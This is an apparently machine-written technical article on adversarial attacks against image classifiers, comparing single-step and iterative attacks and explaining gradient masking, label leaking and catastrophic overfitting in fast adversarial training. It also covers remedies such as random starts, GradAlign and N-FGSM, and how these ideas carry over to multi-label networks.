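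A single straight step to (5, 2) would also have worked, but the gradient at the original image doesn't point that way. Real networks seem to behave similarly. Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to the adversarial examples their attack found. The target's logit changed almost linearly along these lines, with a correlation above 0.9. This suggests that one-step attacks often fail because they choose a poor direction, even though a good straight step exists.

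PGD uses the same update. Its random start helps when the gradient at the original image is unusually uninformative, and it can repeat the search from several starting points. In the L2 version, each step follows the normalised gradient, and PGD then projects the image back onto the ε-ball if the step took it outside.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* allows a fairly clean comparison of one-step and iterative attacks because it used the least likely class as the target for both. The iterative attack took about 10 steps of one level each at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. The table shows how many images Inception v3 still classified correctly.

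| ε (0 to 255 scale) | One step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

At ε = 2, the iterative attack takes only two or three steps, so it has little chance to correct its direction. At larger ε, it keeps improving while the single step does not. Repeating the *untargeted* step helps much less and leaves 25.9% of the images correctly classified at ε = 16.

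BIM and PGD can also stop too early. For example, if α times the number of steps is less than ε, BIM can't reach the edge of its allowed range. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise.

### Gradients that round to zero

Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which can't represent any value between 0.99999994 and 1. A sigmoid score therefore rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds about 17.3.

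Suppose the attacker wants to remove a label with a logit of 18. If the attack lowers the loss for "absent", the label's weight is σ(18) − 0, or almost exactly 1. If the attack instead raises the loss for "present", the weight is σ(18) − 1, which is about −0.000000015 but rounds to zero when a program computes it by subtraction. If no other label contributes to the loss, FGS then leaves the image unchanged.

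The softmax loss behaves the same way. The slope at the target's logit is pₜ − 1, which is close to −1 for an unlikely target t. In an untargeted attack on a confident network, the slope at the correct class's logit, p_y − 1, is close to zero. A targeted attack should therefore rarely have vanishing gradients at the output, as long as the program computes the loss directly from the logits.

If the program computes the score first and then takes −ln(1 − score), a score of 1 gives the logarithm of zero, and the gradient may be invalid. Some programs prevent this by clipping the score to slightly below 1, but this makes the gradient zero even though the loss is far from its minimum.

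Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original images and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial examples. They use this to explain why cross-entropy and a loss based directly on the target's probability perform poorly. But only the probability-based loss has such a small slope at the target's logit, because its slope is proportional to pₜ(1 − pₜ).

A gradient that is tiny but not zero doesn't necessarily stop either attack, because the size of the gradient doesn't affect the size of either step. In practice, FG is more likely to fail, because it squares the slopes to compute the norm, and in 32 bits the square of any number smaller than about 10⁻²³ rounds to zero. FG may then divide by zero in cases where FGS would still work.

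To check for rounding, the tester can count the gradient entries that are exactly zero and repeat the computation with 64-bit numbers. The tester can also compute the gradient of the logit instead of the loss. If the logit's gradient has ordinary values, the problem is in the loss, but if it is also zero, the problem is inside the network.

Defensive distillation is a well-known example of vanishing gradients. It trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, such as 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. The network learns to compensate with much larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. With logits this large, the wrong classes' probabilities and the gradient usually rounded to zero, so earlier attacks failed.

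Dividing the logits by the constant again restored the gradient, and the L-BFGS search then worked. FGS still failed, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why. Their own iterative attacks succeeded on every image. A single step can therefore still fail after the tester restores a vanished gradient, and the tester then has to look for other causes.

Some newer losses avoid this problem by ignoring the scale of the logits. One is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), used in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, a conference paper from April 2026, give its untargeted form for the correct class y as

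−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits (2, 0, −1) and the first class, the DLR loss is −2/3. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the loss, so large logits alone can't make its gradient vanish. DLR compares classes with each other, so it doesn't apply directly to a multi-label network, where each logit has its own threshold.

### Masked gradients

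A network may also have a gradient that looks normal but doesn't lead to nearby adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can cause an attack to miss adversarial examples that still exist.

Carlini and colleagues cite three earlier papers on the problem. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) found that a weak form of adversarial training can cause it. Papernot and colleagues (2017) got around it by querying the network instead of using its gradient, and Athalye and colleagues (2018) used a different loss. The effect can be large. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on images made by one-step attacks, and at ε = 16 it classified 73.9% of such images correctly, but only 1.5% of those made by iterative attacks with the same kind of target.

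A later case involved SABRE, a defence that processes each image before passing it to a classifier. A leading security conference accepted the paper on it in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed several warning signs in its results:

- PGD with 100 steps did less damage than a single FGS step.
- On a speech dataset, accuracy was 83.6% without an attack, but 91.2% under FGS and 95.7% under 20-step PGD.
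- Accuracy was still about 93% at ε = 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, where an attacker can turn any image into solid grey.

The cause was a line of code that replaced the gradient of the processing step with a rough approximation. Such approximations are useful when a step has no usable gradient, but SABRE's step had one. When Carlini removed the approximation and ran 100 iterations, accuracy fell to zero on both MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255).

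The SABRE researchers then released three revised versions, each with a different gradient problem. The second version rounded pixel values with a function that rose in jumps but sloped slightly downwards between them, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. The third rounded inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and the accuracy appear to be 90%. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the perturbation, put it back for the test, and measured an accuracy of zero. In the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing its steps lowered accuracy to 4%.

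Checking the gradient with a very small change to the image wouldn't have exposed the second version, because the function does slope downwards between jumps. It is better to also measure the slope over a wider interval, such as several pixel levels.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the gradient attack with methods that don't use the defended network's gradient:

- Attacks such as SPSA and NES estimate slopes from the network's outputs on slightly different images.
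- The Boundary Attack uses only the network's final answer. It needs many more queries, but it works even if the network doesn't reveal its scores.
- A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a similar, undefended network.
- Random noise of the same size gives a baseline. They suggest trying at least 10,000 samples per image.

All of these attacks should normally do worse than a good white-box attack. If one does better, the gradient is probably masked. The fair comparison is with an iterative gradient attack, because a method that makes thousands of queries could easily beat FGS on a curved network even when the gradient is sound.

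### Targets out of reach

Sometimes no image within the limit meets the target. For a linear network, the attacker can calculate the smallest perturbation that would meet it. In the example with three labels and four pixels, removing "person" requires lowering its logit by 2, and the logit's slopes have an L1 norm of 1.1. The perturbation therefore needs an L∞ norm of at least 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82, so every attack with ε = 1.5 would fail.

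Removing "person" and adding "sheep" at the same time takes a perturbation of at least 2.12. FGS needs 2.22, so it is close to the best possible attack here. If FGS fails at ε = 2, the attacker has to raise the limit or drop one of the targets.

For a deep network, such calculations are only estimates. A practical check is to run an iterative attack from several starting points and raise ε gradually. If the attack succeeds at 10 levels but never at 8, a limit of 8 may well be too small. Proving this requires formal verification, which Carlini and colleagues described in 2019 as often computationally intractable even for modest-sized networks.

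### Why targeted attacks fail more often

A targeted attack on a multi-class network has to make one particular class score higher than all the others, whereas an untargeted attack can cross whichever class boundary is easiest to reach. The target class may be much further from the original image, so the gradient computed at that image has to remain useful over a longer distance.

The difference is large in the 2016 tests by Carlini and Wagner, who searched over ε for each image. Their iterative attack took FGS steps of 1/256. The distances are L∞ norms on a 0 to 1 scale, averaged over the successful attacks.

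| Dataset | Target | FGS success | FGS distance | Iterative success | Iterative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | easiest | 100% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.14 |
| | random | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 |
| | hardest | 0% | – | 100% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest | 99% | 0.015 | 100% | 0.008 |
| | random | 51% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.014 |
| | hardest | 1% | 0.34 | 100% | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | untargeted | 100% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.004 |
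| | random | 2% | 0.064 | 99% | 0.01 |
| | least likely | 0% | – | 98% | 0.03 |

The contrast is clearest on ImageNet. Untargeted FGS succeeded on every image with a change of about one pixel level, but targeted FGS almost never produced a random target class at any ε. The target classes were reachable, because the iterative attack produced them on 99% of the images with an average change of less than three levels. These networks had no defence, so the single step most likely failed because of its direction.

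The exact percentages come from multi-class networks from 2016 and may not hold for newer ones. They also don't reflect the conflicts between labels that arise when a multi-label target keeps many labels unchanged, which reweighting and projection are meant to resolve.

### ML-CW and the cost of stronger attacks

ML-CW, the most successful classification attack in the tests by Song and colleagues, looks for a perturbation r that minimises

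‖r‖ + λ Σⱼ max(0, y′ⱼfⱼ(x + r) − cⱼ)

Here fⱼ is the score for label j, cⱼ is 0.5 y′ⱼ for a sigmoid network, and the second term is the hinge-loss penalty. The attack recomputes this penalty at every step, so unlike a single-step attack, it can stop pushing labels that have met their targets and push back a held label that drifts across its threshold.

The constant λ sets how much the labels count compared with the size of the perturbation. Song and colleagues start with λ = 100,000, then multiply it by ten after each failure and halve it after each success, for ten rounds. They keep the perturbation that satisfies the most labels, or the smallest one if several tie.

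The starting value is probably high because the sigmoid's slope vanishes at large logits. At a logit of 6, the penalty's slope with respect to the logit is only about 0.002. Carlini and Wagner tested a similar penalty on the target's probability in a softmax network. It needed a constant of about a million on average and, in their final setup, reached random MNIST targets on only 55% of images, while a penalty on the logits succeeded on every image. ML-CW might also work better with logits, although the multi-label experiments don't test this.

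The table compares the number of gradient computations for a single image and target.

| Attack and setting | Gradient computations |
|---|---|
| FGS or FG, trying any number of step sizes | 1 |
| BIM at ε = 16, as in Kurakin and colleagues | 20 |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of five starts | 500 |
| ML-CW, as in Song and colleagues | up to 10,000 |
| L2 attack in the loss comparison by Carlini and Wagner | up to 200,000 |

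Twenty gradient computations take little time on any computer that can run the network easily, so saving time is a poor reason to test with FGS alone. Even in 2016, none of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner ran took more than a few minutes per image. The extra time matters more when a program has to attack millions of images during training.

### Do one-step images transfer better?

Kurakin and colleagues argued that one-step attacks are best for an attacker who can't access the target network and has to compute the perturbation on another one. They tested this with four Inception networks and ε = 16. The table gives the averages over all 12 pairs of different networks.

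| | FGS, untargeted | BIM, untargeted | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified by the second network, among images that fooled the first | 54% | 39% | 12% |
| Misclassified by the second network, among all perturbed images | 51% | 46% | 31% |

In the first row, FGS leads BIM by 15 percentage points. This comparison leaves out the images on which FGS failed to fool even the first network. With all images included, the lead shrinks to about five points. The first row matters more to an attacker who can check each image on the first network before using it.

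The last column doesn't show that iteration harms *targeted* transfer, because the comparison has no one-step attack that targets the least likely class. The column also counts any wrong answer, whether or not the second network predicted the target.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the first network. Perturbation size may be another reason. At the same ε, FGS changes almost every value by 16 levels. BIM takes 20 steps of one level, so a value ends up 16 levels away only if at least 18 steps go the same way. BIM images may therefore contain smaller changes overall, and larger changes transfer better.

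Later work mostly tried to make iterative attacks transfer better. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to use images that the first network misclassifies with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack can produce these by requiring the target's logit to exceed all the others by a chosen margin. Such images transferred to distilled networks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity cite a 2023 paper by Weng and colleagues that improved targeted transfer by calibrating this margin. The 2016 result is therefore best read as a comparison between FGS and plain BIM on similar networks.

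### What a failed single step proves

A failed FGS or FG step shows only that one image misses the target, or that every image along one line does if the tester tried every ε. This isn't useful evidence of robustness until stronger attacks have failed too. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGS was never meant to be a strong test, and that many defences resist it almost perfectly. They accept it as one part of an evaluation but not as the only attack.

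After a failed step, the tester should run BIM or PGD with the same target, loss and limit. The iterative attack should do at least as well overall, because it can reach the image that FGS produced. It may still fail on a few images where FGS succeeded, so it makes sense to keep the better result for each image. If it does worse across the whole dataset, the likely causes are a programming error, poor settings or a masked gradient.

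Running the same code on a similar network without the defence will often show whether the attack or the defence caused the miss. If the attack fails there too, the fault is probably in the attack. The success rate of an iterative attack should also rise with ε until the network is no more accurate than guessing. The success rate of FGS often doesn't rise this way because of curvature, so this check is more useful for iterative attacks.

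For a defended network, the tester also has to adapt the attack to the defence, even after running AutoAttack. Carlini says that the SABRE paper based its claim of robustness to adaptive attacks only on AutoAttack having done no better than PGD, and that nobody had designed an attack for SABRE itself.

Even iterative attacks can overestimate robustness if they use an unsuitable loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity compared variants of APGD, the part of AutoAttack that adjusts PGD's step size automatically, running each for 100 steps on networks trained to resist attacks. The table shows the accuracy remaining at ε = 8/255 for one network per dataset.

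| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.4% | 72.6% | 65.2% |
| untargeted, cross-entropy | 70.3% | 44.1% | 37.4% |
| untargeted, DLR | 68.2% | 39.6% | 32.5% |
| targeted DLR, several targets | 67.3% | 38.8% | 31.3% |

The targeted version is strongest here because it tries several target classes and the test counts any wrong answer as a success. It took about seven times as long as the untargeted versions on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a tester who stopped after the cross-entropy attack would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by at least six percentage points, and by more if another attack could succeed where all of these failed.

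## Using single-step attacks in adversarial training

A single step is a weak test of robustness, but it is also a cheap source of training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the worst loss an attacker could cause within ε:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + r, yᵢ; θ) ]

For each batch of images, the program first holds the weights fixed and looks for perturbations that raise the loss for the correct labels. It then holds the perturbations fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

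Adversarial training approximates the worst perturbation by running an attack. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. FGS adds one more of each, while PGD adds one of each for every step. Seven-step PGD therefore needs eight pairs of passes and FGS needs two, so training with PGD should take about four times as long. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 105 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training set) for seven-step PGD and 25 seconds for FGS.

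Kurakin and colleagues were the first to use single-step adversarial training on a large ImageNet network. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with perturbed versions and gave those a weight of 0.3 in the loss. They also drew a new ε for every image, because networks trained at one ε became robust only to that ε. The training lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. A network trained on random signs instead of gradient signs classified 35.0% of FGS images correctly at ε = 8, slightly fewer than a network with no adversarial training.

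### When the perturbation gives away the label

Untargeted FGS uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation depends on that label. Suppose a linear network separates two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1, with the logit w·x. The perturbation is then

r = −εy sign(w)

Every image of one class gets the same pattern, and every image of the other class gets the negative of that pattern. A deeper network could learn to infer the label from the pattern without getting better at classifying the original image.

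Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They trained one network on untargeted FGS images and another on images that step towards the least likely class, then tested each with the attack used in its training:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGS with the correct label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

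The first network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It misclassifies 23.4% of the clean images, and the attack at ε = 8 corrects more than half of these mistakes (at least 12.1 percentage points).

The second attack avoids the problem because the network's output determines the target. The perturbation then depends only on the image and the weights, so it can't add information about the correct label that isn't already in the image. A randomly drawn target works for the same reason. According to Kurakin and colleagues, leaking also disappears with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

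Test perturbations also have to be computed without the correct label. When they were computed from the correct labels at ε = 8, a network trained with random targets classified 76.5% of FGS images correctly, compared with 76.4% of clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the class the network predicts instead. However, using predicted classes in training worked badly, for reasons they don't explain. At ε = 8, a network trained this way classified 40.9% of FGS images correctly, compared with 37.9% for an ordinary network and 76.2% for one trained with least likely classes.

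Label leaking can also be too small to notice. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGS images and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. FGS caused many more errors than that, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy.

Preventing leaks doesn't make a network robust to stronger attacks. Under untargeted BIM at ε = 16, a network trained on least likely classes was 23.2% accurate, slightly less than an ordinary network.

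### How catastrophic overfitting unfolds

Training on FGS images can also fail suddenly. Accuracy against FGS stays high or rises, while accuracy against PGD falls to almost zero within one or a few epochs. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

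1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear around each image. FGS finds almost the worst perturbation, and the average loss under PGD is never more than 5% higher than under FGS.
2. The network becomes moderately robust, with an accuracy of 43.5% under FGS and 40.1% under PGD.
3. Around epoch 23, the input gradient starts to change direction within a very short distance. The average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε drops from 0.95 to 0.05.
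4. FGS now points in a useless direction. Accuracy under FGS jumps to 86.7%, and accuracy under PGD falls to 0.0%.

From then on the network trains on perturbations that barely hurt it, so the training program has no reason to correct the problem.

A small example shows how training on FGS images could reward this. Suppose only one pixel matters, an attacker can change it by any d from −8 to 8, and the answer is correct while a margin stays above zero. The original margin is 2 − 0.5d. Training could flatten it to 2 − 0.1d or bend it into 2 − 1.5d + 0.1875d². All three margins start to fall as d rises from zero, so FGS picks d = 8.

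| Network | Margin at d = 0 | At d = 4 | At d = 8 (FGS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Flattened | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Bent | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Training uses only the last column, where the bent network does best. PGD with small steps stops at d = 4 and finds the mistake.

The collapse can also happen in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies small noise. When they set that filter to zero, the gradient cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't trace the collapse to individual filters in deep networks.

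### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues proposed a simple remedy. Their program starts from a random perturbation with every value between −ε and ε, computes the gradient there, takes one sign step of size α, and clips the total change to ε. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
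|---|---|---|---|
| FGS from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that FGS with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but their table doesn't fully support this. They base the claim on the 45.8% that earlier work reported for PGD training. PGD reached 50.7% when they gave it the same faster learning schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. FGS training does save time, though. On MNIST, they also used formal verification to compute the exact robustness of small networks at ε = 0.1, and FGS and PGD training were almost equal, at 96.8% and 96.7%.

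They suggested that the random start works because it exposes the network to perturbations throughout the ε-ball, while plain FGS only produces perturbations at its corners, where every value changes by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training perturbation to a corner. The network still reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training on perturbations from inside the ball can't be essential.

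Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. Some values start near one limit and step back across the ball, while others hit the limit and lose part of their step. Without pixel limits, the root mean square change is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8 and α = 10 levels, FGS with a random start gives a perturbation about 7.1 levels long, compared with 8 for plain FGS. A shorter step depends less on the gradient staying constant. If the random start helps because of this shorter length, plain FGS with a step of 7 levels should do as well, and it did. With early stopping in each case, accuracy under PGD was 45.4% for the 7-level step, 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full 8-level step.

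With the random start, training still collapses, but at larger perturbations. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, plain FGS training worked up to ε = 6/255, and training with the random start worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was zero. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed, but at a larger ε.

### Penalising gradients that change direction

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

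1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

Here η is random noise within the ε-ball. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, and it does not depend on their lengths. Reducing the penalty keeps the loss close to linear, so FGS continues to find harmful perturbations.

GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, and in training runs of up to 200 epochs. Its main drawback is that training was about three times slower than with plain FGS, because updating the weights requires the derivative of a gradient. It may also be unnecessary at small ε, since plain FGS training on ImageNet did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255 on ImageNet, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGS did not, the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with several random seeds, so this reversal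 may have been chance.

In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues introduced N-FGSM. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, the method uses larger random noise and doesn't clip the result to the ε-ball. With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, for example, a value can change by up to 3ε. If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's signs, the root mean square change is about 1.5ε before pixel clipping. Such perturbations are longer than those of plain FGS, so shortening the perturbation can't be the only way noise helps.

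In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They report that aligning the logits instead of the gradients halves the training time and improves the results, and that adding noise to the image works even without alignment. Noise may therefore produce some of the benefit that the GradAlign paper attributes to its penalty.

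### Competing explanations from 2025 and 2026

Later papers give conflicting explanations of what triggers the collapse. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to individual training images on which the step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these appear before the collapse. Its proposed remedy, AAER, penalises changes in the network's behaviour on such images, and the thesis reports that it eliminates catastrophic overfitting with almost no extra computation.

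*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. On this account, the network overfits to the FGS perturbation, which acts as a trigger. This resembles label leaking, where the network also uses the perturbation to predict the label.

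*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) instead examines the weights. Pan retrained a network with plain FGS and saved both the network and a running average of its weights every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

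Pan then tested weights along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, PGD accuracy fell along these lines by 69% to 77% of its starting value, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the end. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't reverse the drift.

If that is right, the collapse doesn't help the network in the way the one-pixel example suggests. But the training used strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class to roughly 0.64 instead of 1. With ten classes, the loss then can't fall below about 1.44, while a uniform guess gives a loss of only 2.30. Even a large gain in accuracy under FGS would therefore lower the loss by a fairly small percentage. Pan also concedes that the drift in plain FGS training has a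 consistent direction, which suggests that something does push the weights that way.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on a validation set falls more than 8 percentage points below its best. This isn't enough for plain FGS training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined it with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs of the combined method collapsed without the resets, and none of four did with them. Four runs are too few to establish reliability, and Pan calculates that no collapses in four runs is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The results are also sensitive to the threshold. With 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch too late and finished with 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.6%.

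### Comparing the remedies under one protocol

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty training methods with the same networks, data and schedule. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, as mean ± standard deviation over three runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGS | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 |
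| Random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 |

N-FGSM nearly matches GradAlign in a third of the time. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, comes within about half a percentage point of PGD. This result suggests that label leaking and catastrophic overfitting may be related, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

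These figures don't show how often each method collapses. Pan and Yao keep the version of the network with the best PGD accuracy on validation images, so a run that collapses later can still score well. Plain FGS gets 37.3% here, although Pan's run with it fell to 0.5% on the validation images.

Methods that work on CIFAR-10 can do poorly on other datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where LIET scored 26.6%. Pan reports that a version of AAER averaged 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.7, so results varied widely between runs. This conflicts with the thesis's claim that AAER eliminates the problem. Pan co-authored LIET, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

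A good one-step method can come close to PGD training on these small-image datasets with less than half the computation. Researchers still don't agree on why the collapse happens, and a developer can't assume a remedy will work on a new dataset.

### What carries over to sigmoid networks

The same training objective works for a multi-label network if L is the sigmoid loss summed over the labels. With correct labels yⱼ coded as 0 and 1, the untargeted FGS perturbation is

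r = ε sign(Σⱼ (σ(zⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇ₓzⱼ)

The sign of each label's weight depends on whether the label applies, so the perturbation can leak the value of every label. The leak should be strongest for labels the network gets wrong, because they have the largest weights. But the labels' patterns overlap in a single shared perturbation, which may make each pattern harder to read.

Choosing a target without using the correct labels needs more care in a multi-label network than in a multi-class one. In a multi-class network with 1,000 classes, knowing that "car" is one of the 999 wrong answers gives almost no information about the correct one. But a sigmoid label has only one wrong value, so a target built by reversing the correct labels reveals them completely. To avoid this, the developer can reverse the network's own decisions, either for all labels or for a random selection.

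It isn't clear how well this would work in training. For a single sigmoid label, stepping away from the network's decision gives the same perturbation as stepping towards the opposite one. Stepping away corresponds to the predicted-class method, which barely helped Kurakin and colleagues, but stepping towards the opposite decision corresponds to the least-likely-class method, which they recommend, so their results don't indicate which outcome to expect.

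Catastrophic overfitting doesn't obviously depend on the softmax either. It arises when the input gradient changes direction within ε, which can happen with any loss. GradAlign needs only input gradients, so developers can apply it unchanged to the sigmoid loss. But the experiments described above on label leaking and catastrophic overfitting all used networks that pick one class, so their percentages and safe values of ε may not hold for multi-label networks.

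### A multi-label network trained with FGS and PGD

*The Demon is in Ambiguity* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used both attacks to train a network that recognises activities in photographs. Its 504 labels are verbs, and several can apply at once, as when a classroom scene shows both "teaching" and "writing". Each training image has only one verb marked as present. For testing, Lin and colleagues had people add the missing verbs to 25,200 images, which raised the average to 4.74 verbs per image.

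They wanted adversarial training to give the network smoother boundaries between similar verbs, and so better predictions on ordinary photographs. They measured this with mean average precision and with top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the highest-scoring verb is the one originally marked:

| Training | Mean average precision | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 55.9% | 48.3% |
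| FGS | 56.3% | 48.5% |
| PGD | 57.0% | 48.3% |

Training with either attack improved mean average precision, and PGD helped more. The gain of 0.4 points from FGS is small, and Lin and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs. They attribute PGD's advantage to more accurate gradients, but their printed formula for PGD shows only one FGS step followed by a projection. Unless the code repeats the step, more accurate gradients can't explain the difference.

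The experiment reports results only on unperturbed photographs, so it doesn't test robustness or show whether the network leaked labels or suffered catastrophic overfitting. A collapsed network could even score better, since clean accuracy rose during the collapse that Pan recorded.

A developer can check a multi-label network for label leaking and catastrophic overfitting with little extra work. To check for leaking, the developer can compute FGS perturbations from the correct labels and from the network's own decisions, then compare the accuracy for each label. If accuracy is much higher when the perturbations come from the correct labels, the network is probably inferring the labels from the perturbation. To check for catastrophic overfitting, the developer can run PGD on a few hundred validation images after every epoch. The attack must be strong enough to reveal the collapse. In Pan's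 experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD was 86% after ten-step PGD had already exposed it.
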